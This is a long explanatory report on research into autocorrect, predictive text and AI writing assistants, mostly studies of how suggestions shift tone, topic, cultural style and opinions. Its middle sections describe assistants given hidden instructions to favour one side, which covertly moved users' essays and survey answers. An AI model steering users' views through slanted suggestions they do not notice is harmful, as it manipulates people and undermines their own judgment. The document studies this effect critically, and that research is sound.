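Switching to a different spreadsheet program may not protect gene names for long. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone, while LibreOffice had no way to switch conversion off permanently. When Abeysooriya and colleagues later tested four programs, Excel and Google Sheets converted gene names, while LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not. A researcher who moved to Google Sheets in 2016 to avoid conversion would have lost that protection within five years, possibly without realizing it.

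The new names only help if people use them. One file in Ziemann's July 2026 report, which the program classified as a list of human genes, has 288 suspicious five-digit numbers. They correspond to dates in March, September and December 2025, so someone was probably still putting the old symbols through a spreadsheet that year, long after the committee had replaced them. The committee names only human genes, but Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names that Excel turned into dates, across 104 species and strains.

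### Phone keyboards

Phone autocorrect affects far more people than gene name errors do, but there is much less evidence about the mistakes it leaves behind. Good field data are hard to find on how often it changes a word, how often people undo the change, and how many wrong changes remain when they send the message. The available figures mostly come from laboratories.

Phones need some correction. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) puts the error rate for typing on a touchscreen at 8–9% per letter. At 8.5%, about 36% of five-letter words would contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. The paper also warns that a keyboard that corrects too aggressively will change words people typed correctly, "sometimes without the user noticing". Its example is "you're far" becoming "you're fat", since R and T are neighbouring keys and the language model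 may rate "fat" as more likely.

*Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages on Touchscreen Phones* (2016) reports an automatic correction rate of 50% when people typed in English in a laboratory, and about 1% when they dictated. The 50% is probably the share of phrases corrected, rather than words. It doesn't measure how many of the corrections were right, and phone keyboards have changed a lot since then.

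*Exploring the Impact of Word Prediction Assistive Features on Smartphone Keyboards for Blind Users* (2024) compared blind participants' typing with and without word prediction, which offers words but doesn't replace any. With prediction, the rate of errors they fixed rose from 5.8% to 7.4%, and the rate of errors they left in fell from 3.2% to 2.4%. The researchers attribute this to participants hearing wrong words read aloud. If that is right, a keyboard that announced its corrections might leave fewer wrong corrections in the text, though it would also interrupt people much more often.

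Laboratory results may not carry over to everyday messages. Researchers usually ask participants to copy set phrases, so they know what each person meant to type. But *WildKey* (2021), which describes a tool for studying typing in daily life, points out that people don't naturally type this way. With real messages, researchers have to guess what the person intended. Keyboard companies could count how often people undo a correction, but this would leave out wrong corrections that people never noticed, which would look the same in their logs as right ones.

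## Reviews, self-introductions and political chats: suggestions that change tone and topic

Text suggestions can change how positive a review sounds, how much detail a description contains and what people mention when they introduce themselves. Researchers have measured these changes in experiments where the suggestions took no political side. Most of these experiments did not measure whether the writers' own views also changed. The largest one that did, on conversations about gun policy, found no sign that they had.

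### Tone in restaurant reviews

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their own phones. Before writing, they chose two above-average and two below-average experiences and gave each a star rating. As they wrote, the keyboard offered three phrases at a time. Each person wrote two reviews with positive-leaning suggestions and two with negative-leaning ones.

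People in early trials tended to ignore suggestions that didn't fit what they were writing. The system therefore generated 400 possible phrases and estimated how typical each was of a five-star review, or of a one-star review for the negative version. It started with the three most likely phrases and replaced them with more positive or negative ones only if the new phrase was at least about 36% as likely as the one it replaced. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" so that participants would see them as a way to save time, not as hints about what to write.

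Judges rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 (none) to 2 (clearly positive). The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.4. Arnold and colleagues estimate that switching from negative to positive suggestions increased positive content 77% as much as one extra star did. Negative content, which the judges rated separately, did not clearly differ.

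Everyone in this experiment wrote with suggestions, so the difference could come from the positive suggestions, the negative ones or both. The "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the positive ones), which may be why they didn't make the reviews more negative.

After each review, participants rated the restaurant again. On average, their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with positive suggestions and 0.10 stars with negative ones. The gap of 0.17 stars was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 38 people could easily miss a small change in opinion.

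A keyboard's suggestions can skew positive even if nobody intends it. Researchers trained a model on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating from one to five, then compared its suggestions with what reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, judges found the suggestion more positive than the reviewer's own text in 164 of 263 cases. One possible reason is that even one-star reviews contain friendly phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me".

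### Fewer unexpected words

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), a later study by the same researchers, did include writing without suggestions. In it, 109 people each captioned 12 photos, four with three suggested words always on the screen, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the system was confident. The language model had no access to the photos, so its suggestions depended only on the text written so far.

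The researchers called a word predictable if the keyboard would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. They could work this out afterwards, even for captions written without suggestions. Those captions averaged 14.6 words, 6.7 of them unpredictable. With suggestions always visible, captions averaged 13.9 words, about 5.6 of them unpredictable. The predictable share rose from 55% to 61%.

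Losing one word per caption is minor, but the missing word may often be an informative one. Arnold and colleagues suspect that suggestions sometimes lead people to skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested and taps it, leaving out the color. Captions written with constant suggestions did seem to contain fewer color words, though the researchers only thought to check this after seeing the data.

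Participants still liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with no suggestions 20 times. Most people did type faster with suggestions and leave fewer typos. But a writer can't easily notice that she has left out a detail she would have included on a different keyboard.

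### What people mention about themselves

Suggestions can also affect which subjects people write about. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), 200 people introduced themselves to potential guests on a home-sharing site. The researchers further trained three versions of GPT-2 on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles. One version mostly suggested text about hobbies and interests, another about work and education, and another about hospitality. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version. They excluded eight people whose assistant produced no suggestions, leaving 192.

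This table shows the average number of words people wrote on each topic:

| The assistant's favored topic | Hobbies | Work | Hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work and education | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality and guests | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People wrote roughly twice as much about their hobbies or their work when the assistant favored that topic. The effect on hospitality was weaker, probably because everyone writing to future guests had reason to mention it.

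This experiment had no group without an assistant either, so it can't show which version moved people furthest from what they would normally say. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic knew which assistant each person had used. This could have influenced their decisions in unclear cases, but it probably doesn't explain a doubling.

Poddar and colleagues also examined whether suggestions influence people even when they don't accept them. People with the hobby assistant wrote about 12 more words on hobbies than people with the work assistant. After the researchers adjusted for how many suggested words each person had accepted, the gap was still about 10 words. They conclude that people also got ideas from suggestions they didn't accept. This is plausible, but the adjusted comparison is less reliable than the original because people chose how much to accept. If the conclusion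 is right, logs of accepted text don't capture all of the suggestions' influence.

### National writing styles

In the experiments on reviews and self-introductions, the researchers chose which way the assistants leaned. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without telling it to favor any culture. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned who got inline autocomplete. Everyone wrote in English about their favorite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

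The model's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. On average, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task, and Americans accepted 19%. All participants together accepted 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. This figure is presumably lower because people who ignore suggestions and keep typing see many more of them, so they count for more in the total. Accepted text made up 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'.

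The researchers used another model to turn each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with a maximum score of 1. Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). The statistical tests make this result look more certain than it is, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

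Greater similarity could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, that Americans wrote more like Indians, or that both moved toward the model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and the reverse. Suggestions brought Indians closer to Americans' unassisted writing (d = 0.22) more than they brought Americans closer to Indians' (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the Indian participants' greater use of the suggested text may explain part of the difference.

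The leave-request emails are some of the most interesting evidence because they don't mention festivals or foods that would reveal where a writer lives. A simple program could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. That is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55% of the emails with suggestions. However, there were only 65 of these emails.

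There is less evidence that suggestions changed what people said they liked. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, compared with none of the 24 without. If those three would have chosen sushi anyway, there was still about a one in five chance that all of them would be in the larger group. Christmas was about equally popular in both groups. Suggestions more clearly changed how people described Indian things. One participant without suggestions wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while essays with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe many festivals.

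A newer experiment shows that AI suggestions can also move people's writing toward non-Western styles. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees used their own language to write three difficult emails to a boss, one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar phrases per 100 words.

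Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer of these phrases per 100 words with the direct draft than when they wrote alone, while Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft. A draft that matched the writer's national style changed the count by only about 0.2 for Japanese participants and 0.5 for Americans.

Much of this pattern arose because people edited the drafts so little. On average, the draft supplied more than 85% of the final text in every group, so the emails had roughly the draft's style. The change was largest for writers whose own style was furthest from it. Sakai and colleagues also picked drafts that differed as much as possible, and they analysed only people who asked for a draft both times, who were 97% of the Japanese participants but 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who declined wanted to say what they really felt, so the effect on Americans in general would be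 smaller.

People are more willing to reject single words. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) asked 414 people to write short stories, either alone or with a keyboard that suggested up to three next words. The suggestions followed gender stereotypes for some stories, for example by making a doctor a man, and went against stereotypes for others. Suggestions that went against stereotypes led to more stories that did the same, such as those with female characters in male-dominated jobs, but only in some scenarios. Participants also overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones. Stereotypical stories remained more common in every scenario, even when every suggestion went against the stereotype.

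People often rejected suggestions that clashed with their expectations in the stories, but in the emails the clashing drafts changed the text most. Length may explain the difference, since correcting a pronoun takes a second, while changing the manner of a whole email means rewriting most of it.

### Politer arguments about gun policy

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions could make political arguments more pleasant. In October 2022, the researchers paired 1,574 Americans for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant that used GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's.

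On every other turn, the assistant offered the writer three new versions of their message before they sent it. One restated the other person's point to show that the writer had understood it. Another acknowledged that the other view was legitimate, with phrases like "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit any message or send the original.

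Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 rephrasings, or about two thirds. But they also report that people replaced 899 original messages with a rephrasing, which is exactly half of 1,798. Perhaps 1,798 and 2,742 both count each event twice, once for each person in the chat, in which case the rate would still be two thirds. The rate is far higher than is typical for autocomplete, partly because the assistant held up the message until the writer made a choice, so nobody could dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type.

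The assistant mainly benefited the writer's chat partner. When it stepped in at least once, partners rated the conversation's quality, on measures such as feeling heard and respected, about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without an assistant. Partners also scored about 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect opponents' views in general, and about 6 points higher in chats that lasted long enough for all four planned interventions. People who used the assistant didn't find their own conversations better, but their respect for opponents rose by nearly as much as their partners' did.

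Only 44% of participants were in a chat that ran to its full length, so the researchers compared chats of equal length with and without the assistant. This comparison works as long as the assistant didn't affect who left. When they contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no evidence that the effects had lasted.

Participants answered the same questions about gun policy before and after the chat. Their views moved slightly on average, but those of people who used the assistant, and of their partners, moved no more than those of people who chatted without it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the experiment as a case of "improving how citizens communicate without influencing what they believe".

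That is a reasonable summary, but the experiment can't rule out a small influence. If half of the chats had an assistant, a rough calculation suggests the study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about d = 0.17 among the people who used it. It could easily have missed a shift half that size. The assistant also helped people on both sides of the issue. If it made everyone a little more moderate, supporters and opponents of stricter laws would move in opposite directions, and a simple average of their views wouldn't show this.

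The assistant was probably also less likely than an opinionated one to change people's views. It didn't argue for or against gun control, and many Americans have held firm views on guns for years.

### Changing the manner or changing the claim

The obvious explanation for the gun policy result is that the assistant changed how people phrased their points without changing the points. Suppose the resident from the earlier example writes "Closing the street is a stupid idea". An assistant might suggest "I see why people want a quieter street, but I don't think closing it is a good idea". If she accepts it, she sounds kinder but still opposes the plan. If she instead accepts "Closing the street could work if deliveries are still allowed", she has taken a different position.

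Argyle and colleagues found that the rephrasings stayed on the same topics as the original messages. But this doesn't show that people's claims stayed the same, because "ban all handguns" and "never ban handguns" are on the same topic. The rephrased messages also contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement. Hedges are polite, but they also weaken claims. A person who changes "this law will fail" to "I worry this law might fail" tells her partner she is less sure.

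In a restaurant review, tone is nearly inseparable from content, because the tone conveys how good the restaurant is. The choice of topic can also affect what opinion readers take away. If an assistant keeps suggesting sentences about traffic noise, the resident may write a comment that is true and that she fully agrees with, but that leaves out her worry about the shops. Her neighbours could reasonably conclude that she supports the closure.

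These experiments therefore give good evidence that suggestions change what readers learn about a writer, but much less evidence about whether they change what the writer believes. The seven experiments covered reviews, captions, self-introductions, stories, gun policy chats and, in two cases, national styles. Only those on reviews and gun policy have reported comparing people's opinions before and after writing, and neither found a clear effect of the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues, however, found a shift in attitudes when an assistant favored one side of the social media question.

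The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that suggestions change beliefs only when they favor one side. For example, people may care less about social media's effect on society than about guns, and so change their minds about it more easily. A better test would use one topic and randomly assign people to get no suggestions, suggestions that only change the tone, or suggestions that favor one side. Everyone would then answer the same questions about their views, and independent readers would judge what position each text expresses.

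## The 2023 social media experiment: suggestions that favour one side

Jakesch and colleagues had already run part of such a test in their 2023 study, which used a single question, whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 1,506 people in the United States to three groups. The control group of 507 people wrote without an assistant, 508 people had an assistant that favored social media, and 491 had one that criticized it. All three groups then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

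The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants were 38 years old on average, and six in ten leaned liberal. They saw a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The task took about six minutes and paid $1.50.

When a writer with an assistant paused for three quarters of a second, the software requested a suggestion, which began to appear in grey less than a second later. The suggestion was at least two sentences long and appeared letter by letter. Each press of the tab key accepted only one word, which probably made it harder to accept a long passage without reading it than in tools that insert everything at once.

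### Keeping the model on one side

The assistants ran on GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives. To make the suggestions favour one side, the researchers had the software insert text, hidden from the writer, before the writer's own. This text contained the discussion question and the words "Explain why social media is good for society", with "bad" replacing "good" for the critical assistant.

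In early trials, this wasn't enough, because when someone argued strongly for one side, the model continued their argument instead of following its instruction. The researchers therefore added a second instruction, placed just before the writer's latest sentence, to continue the essay with one sentence explaining why social media is good (or bad).

A writer with the favorable assistant might type "Social media makes teenagers anxious. It also spreads lies." The model then receives, in order, the question, the first instruction, the sentence about teenagers, a second instruction to praise social media, and the sentence about lies. Because the second instruction is near the end of the text, it has more influence on what the model writes next. The software removes both instructions before it shows the suggestion.

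The judges also labelled a sample of suggestions, and 86% of the full sentences took the intended side. Only 62% of the suggestions that completed a writer's sentence did, presumably because the writer's opening words limited how the sentence could end.

The early trials suggest that an ordinary autocomplete tool, without a hidden instruction, will often suggest text that supports the writer's existing view. Such a tool might make people's arguments longer or more fluent without pulling everyone in the same direction. The experiment shows the effect of suggestions when the model is instructed to favour one side, which may be quite different from the effect of a typical product.

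### How much people accepted

On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting suggested text. They wrote about 25% jointly with the model, typically by starting a sentence and accepting the rest, and accepted 11.5% in full. About one in four people accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than 75% of their post. Posts were about six sentences long with or without an assistant.

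People took 15% of their sentences entirely from the assistant when it supported their earlier opinion, compared with 8% when it contradicted them. But even people it contradicted used some of its text in more than a quarter of their sentences. They may not have changed their position each time they did this, since a critic of social media can agree that it helps people keep in touch.

### The change in the posts

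Each judge labelled 25 sentences as arguing that social media is good for society, bad for society, both or neither. The posts contained 9,223 sentences, so the judges could have labelled at most about a third of them twice. When two judges labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. Their agreement statistics imply that they would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance.

This table gives the main results for the posts and for the survey afterwards:

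| | Critical assistant | No assistant | Favorable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences arguing that social media is good | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Sentences arguing that it is bad | 53% | 36% | 25% |
| People who said in the survey that it is good for society | 26% | 35% | 45% |
| People who said in the survey that it is not | 41% | 33% | 25% |

Each assistant increased the share of sentences on its side by 17 percentage points. This is the difference of about 0.29 (d = 0.5) on the scale from −1 to 1 described earlier.

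Readers can use the table to check whether the figures Jakesch and colleagues report, 2.04 for the favorable assistant and 2.0 for the critical one, are odds ratios. Without an assistant, 28% of sentences were favorable, so the odds were 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.389. Multiplying these odds by 2.04 gives 0.793, which corresponds to a share of 0.793 / 1.793, or 44%. The actual share with the favorable assistant was 45%. If favorable sentences had been 2.04 times as common, the share would have been 57%.

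The same calculation for the critical assistant starts from 36% and gives 53%, which exactly matches the reported share. (In one place, Jakesch and colleagues give 38% instead of 36%, but the percentages there add up to 105%.) So both figures are odds ratios. The critical assistant made sentences on its side about 1.5 times as common, and the other assistant about 1.6 times.

Waldron (2023) wrote in the Cornell University article *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an assistant were "twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant". Waldron misread the odds ratio and presented a result about sentences as one about whole paragraphs.

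The margin of error is probably too narrow as well. The published range for the 2.04 is 1.83 to 2.30, which is about what you get by treating every sentence as independent, even though each person wrote about six. Counting each person's sentences as only one would still give a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.7, so there is little doubt that the assistants changed the posts.

It is less clear that they changed anything beyond the text people accepted. Suppose the 11.5% of sentences that people accepted in full were favorable 86% of the time, and the 25% they wrote jointly were favorable 62% of the time, in line with the judges' check of the suggestions. If those sentences would otherwise have been favorable 28% of the time, accepted text alone would raise the favorable share by

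0.115 × (0.86 − 0.28) + 0.25 × (0.62 − 0.28) ≈ 0.15.

That is 15 of the 17 points. For the critical assistant, the same calculation gives about 12 of 17. These estimates are rough, because people chose which suggestions to accept and many would have written something similar anyway. But they show that the posts could have changed this much even if people's own sentences had barely changed. We need the survey to learn whether the assistants affected what people thought.

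### The change in the survey

The survey's main question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had the favorable assistant (effect size d = 0.22) and 26% of those who had the critical one (d = 0.19). Both effects were statistically significant.

These effects are less than half as large as the effect on the posts, which makes sense if people sometimes accepted sentences they didn't fully believe. But part of the gap may come from how opinions were measured. A single question with three possible answers is a cruder measure than six sentences, and random variation in the answers makes d smaller.

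The survey also asked how social media affects relationships and mental health, whether it spreads false information and hate, and whether the government should regulate it, but Jakesch and colleagues report effects only for the overall question. Results for the regulation question would be useful, because a person can become a little more positive about social media in general without changing her mind about any policy.

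The researchers didn't ask people for their views before the task, because someone who has just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. At the end, they asked people what they had believed before taking part. Random assignment should have made these earlier views similar across the groups, but the views people recalled differed by 14% of a standard deviation in the direction their assistant favoured, about two thirds as large as the effect on current opinions.

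This could mean that people's views changed and they then misremembered their old ones, which would not surprise psychologists. It would also explain why so few felt the assistant had influenced them. Alternatively, people may have fitted their answers about both their present and past views to the post they had just written. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Were people just saving time?

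Participants received the same pay however long they took, so they had a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly. If this explains the results, the posts would be weak evidence of what participants thought.

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether convenience explained the effect by grouping people according to how long they spent writing. Among those who took less than 160 seconds, the assistants moved the posts by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1. Among those who took four to six minutes, the effect was 0.20 (d = 0.34). They conclude that convenience contributed but doesn't explain all of it, because five minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences.

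This is good evidence against the simplest version of the convenience explanation, in which people press tab until they have five sentences and then leave. It is weaker evidence of how much convenience matters, because the assistant can affect how long someone takes. People who build most of their post from suggestions tend to finish quickly, so the fast writers with an assistant will include many of them. The fast writers in the control group are people who type quickly or have little to say. Random assignment doesn't make these two sets of fast writers comparable, although it does for the full groups.

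Slow writers may also have accepted text for convenience. Someone can spend four minutes thinking about two sentences and then let the model write the other three. Others may have taken longer because they stopped to wait for suggestions.

The survey is probably better evidence than the writing times that convenience wasn't the only influence. Writers may accept a suggested sentence to save effort, but that doesn't explain why they give a different answer later, when choosing "yes" takes no more effort than choosing "no". Even if convenience fully explains the posts, something else must have changed the survey answers. Jakesch and colleagues raise the possibility that people without firm views infer their opinions from what they have just written.

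### Who noticed the slant

After the survey, the researchers asked the people with assistants whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose opinion the assistant supported, only 10% disagreed that they were. Among those it contradicted, 30% disagreed, but 52% agreed. Most people also considered the assistant knowledgeable, including 66% of those it contradicted.

The question asks about two things at once, so a writer who notices that every suggestion criticizes social media but thinks the criticism is reasonable has no obvious way to answer. Some people who agreed may therefore have noticed the slant. But 86% of the full sentences took one side, so it is still surprising that about half of the people who held the opposite opinion had no complaint.

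It is harder to judge whether people noticed the assistant's influence on them. When asked whether it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, 34% of those whose views it supported agreed, as did 20% of those whose views it contradicted. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that people were often unaware of the influence. But the favorable assistant raised the share who said social media is good by 10 percentage points, which could happen if only about one in ten people changed their answer because of it. The rest could truthfully say that it hadn't changed their minds. More people reported some influence than a 10-point rise requires, though they may not have been the same people whose answers changed.

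Noticing the slant might not have helped much anyway. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People who recognized that their chatbot was biased were not clearly less influenced by it. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly choose whom to tell about the bias. Stronger bias may be both easier to notice and more influential, which could hide a real benefit of noticing.

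### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues contrast latent persuasion, in which a model makes some views easier to express than others, with persuasion by someone who writes a message to change people's minds.

A shopkeepers' association might send the resident commenting on the street closure a leaflet against the plan. She would know who wrote it and what they wanted, so she could discount it or look for the other side's leaflet. With latent persuasion, her own software offers "which would hurt local shops" but no phrase about cleaner air, so the first idea takes one keystroke and the second takes a sentence of typing. If she accepts the suggestion, it appears under her own name. The company that made the software may not know that its suggestions favour one side, and her neighbour may get different ones.

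Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Waldron that "the process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". People may therefore be less cautious with AI suggestions than they would be with an advertisement.

The researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions by giving the model hidden instructions to take one side. The experiment therefore tests whether suggestions can influence people, but not whether an unintended slant would be strong enough to matter.

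*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on unintended slants in AI text that people read. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two historical events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version and others GPT-4o's. When the researchers didn't tell GPT-4o to take a political side, its readers gave slightly more liberal answers on related issues than Wikipedia's readers did (d = 0.14). When they told it to write from a liberal perspective, the effect was twice as large (d = 0.28).

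An unintended slant therefore had about half the effect of a deliberate one. This doesn't show that unintended slants in autocomplete also have half the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found, because writers can ignore a suggestion much more easily than readers can ignore a text they have been asked to read. Most of the readers also probably knew little about the events described, and the comparison depends on Wikipedia's own framing.

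Research on deliberate persuasion gives a rough sense of scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with chatbots instructed to change their minds on political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's agreement 2.9 points more on a 100-point scale, or 41% more, than a 200-word message by the same model. This implies a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation.

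To put the social media survey on a similar scale, we can count "no" as 0, a neutral answer as 50 and "yes" as 100. The control group then averages 51 and the group with the favorable assistant averages 60. This 9-point difference is about as large as the effect of the persuasive messages, even though the assistant never addressed the writer directly.

The comparison is very loose, though. The studies covered different issues in different countries, and on a three-option question a slight change of mind can show up as a 50-point jump. People probably also had firmer views on many of the political issues.

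### What two opposed assistants can rule out

Participants took no survey before the task, but with about 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce differences in prior opinion as large as those in the later survey. It would be even less likely to make the favorable group more positive than the control group and the critical group more negative. Without an earlier survey, however, the experiment can't show who changed. The result could come from a few people who switched sides or from many undecided people who moved slightly, and firm opponents of an assistant's view may not have moved at all.

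Fisher and colleagues did ask for opinions before and after participants talked to a chatbot. They chose obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more supportive of the conservative-leaning topics than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that people can move toward a view their party tends to oppose, at least on issues they haven't thought much about. But the participants were asking a chatbot for information, so they had more reason to believe it than someone whose writing software is finishing her sentences.

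The social media experiment also had no neutral assistant, so the control group differed from the others both in seeing no slanted text and in writing without interruptions from an assistant. Perhaps any assistant would make people more positive about social media, for example because they enjoyed using new technology.

Comparing the two assistants answers this objection. Both groups had the same editor, delays and model, and the hidden instructions differed only in using the word "good" or "bad". In the "good" group, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 26% in the "bad" group. If merely having an assistant had made people more positive, both groups would have become more positive. They moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, so the slant must have affected their answers.

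The results from the two assistants don't show what a neutral one would do. It might have no effect, or it might lead people to write more balanced posts and become less sure of their views. A model that hasn't been instructed to take sides may still change opinions. On the liberal-leaning topics in Fisher and colleagues' study, both Democrats and Republicans moved in a liberal direction after using the neutral chatbot, and the liberal chatbot had no clear additional effect. A study that used only a neutral assistant as its baseline could therefore miss part of the influence. However, their study had no group without a chatbot, so the movement may have come from thinking about an unfamiliar topic for a few minutes.

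Comparing assistants with opposite slants doesn't remove demand effects, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would move toward whichever side their assistant took. However, few participants guessed the study's purpose, and most didn't complain about the slant. This is evidence against demand effects, because participants who didn't notice the slant couldn't have followed it deliberately.

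The experiment also had no group that read the same arguments without writing. The suggestions may have worked just by mentioning benefits and harms that people hadn't thought of. If so, a short list of them might have had the same effect. The team's 2026 follow-up added a comparison of this kind.

### A mild topic and an immediate survey

Jakesch and colleagues chose the question about social media because it was easy to discuss and people didn't have entrenched views on it. In the control group, about a third said yes, a third said no and a third were neutral. This split is close to ideal for detecting influence, because opinions could shift either way and many people had no position to defend. The same assistants would probably have a smaller effect on opinions about abortion or gun control. Waldron reports that the team repeated the experiment with a second topic and the assistants again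 swayed people. The 2026 follow-up covers more topics.

The assistant's strong slant makes the effect larger than most real tools would produce in a single session. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that their design could also underestimate real influence, because participants used the assistant once for a few minutes, while people use their email program every day. The experiment gives no evidence that the effects add up with repeated use. People might learn to ignore a tool's slant, or the first few suggestions might have most of the effect.

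Participants answered the survey in the same session, so the experiment didn't measure how long the change lasted. The effects of deliberate persuasion by AI fade considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up, about 15% of the original.

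If the effect of the favourable assistant faded at similar rates, the 10-point increase in people who called social media good would shrink to about 4 or 1.5 points. The effect could fade more slowly, because people may remember an argument better if they helped to write it, or faster, because they may have given it little thought. Jakesch and colleagues expected the change to be temporary and no greater than the usual effect of advertising.

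The researchers can't easily find this out from the same participants. For ethical reasons, they later debriefed the people who had taken part in the experiment and its pilot studies, explaining the experiment and giving them a link to a balanced overview of the arguments about social media. The debriefing was completed by 1,469 people, and any later survey of them would also measure the debriefing's effects.

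## The 2026 follow-up: five societal topics, a list of arguments and warnings

Four of the five researchers behind the social media experiment and two new colleagues have since tested opinionated assistants on five political topics. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

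The new experiments fill two gaps in the 2023 study, which had no survey before the writing task and no group that read the same arguments without an assistant. Naaman, the senior author, gave another reason for the new work in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. When the team wrote the earlier paper, people asked why anyone would bias an AI on purpose, which he now considers "a very plausible scenario".

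### Standardized testing, with suggestions or a list

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. One group wrote without help. A second had an assistant running on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. It suggested about 24 words at a time, roughly one long sentence, which the writer could accept by pressing tab. A third group had no assistant but read a list of AI-written arguments for testing before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design.

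Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the study's purpose harder to guess. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, answers ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". People who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. People who read the list shifted less.

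A shift of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. It could also mean that one in eight went all the way from no to yes, though that seems much less likely. The shift equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 9 in the rough conversion of the 2023 results. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is typical for a question like this, the effect size d was about 0.4, twice the 2023 figure.

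The larger effect doesn't necessarily mean newer models are more persuasive. The suggestions were fairly long, a five-point scale picks up small changes that a three-option question misses, and many people probably don't have firm views on standardized tests.

### Four more topics and an earlier measurement

In the other experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms (GMOs) or fracking. The researchers gave the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, a liberal slant on the death penalty and GMOs and a conservative slant on felon voting and fracking. For example, when a participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested that it "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment".

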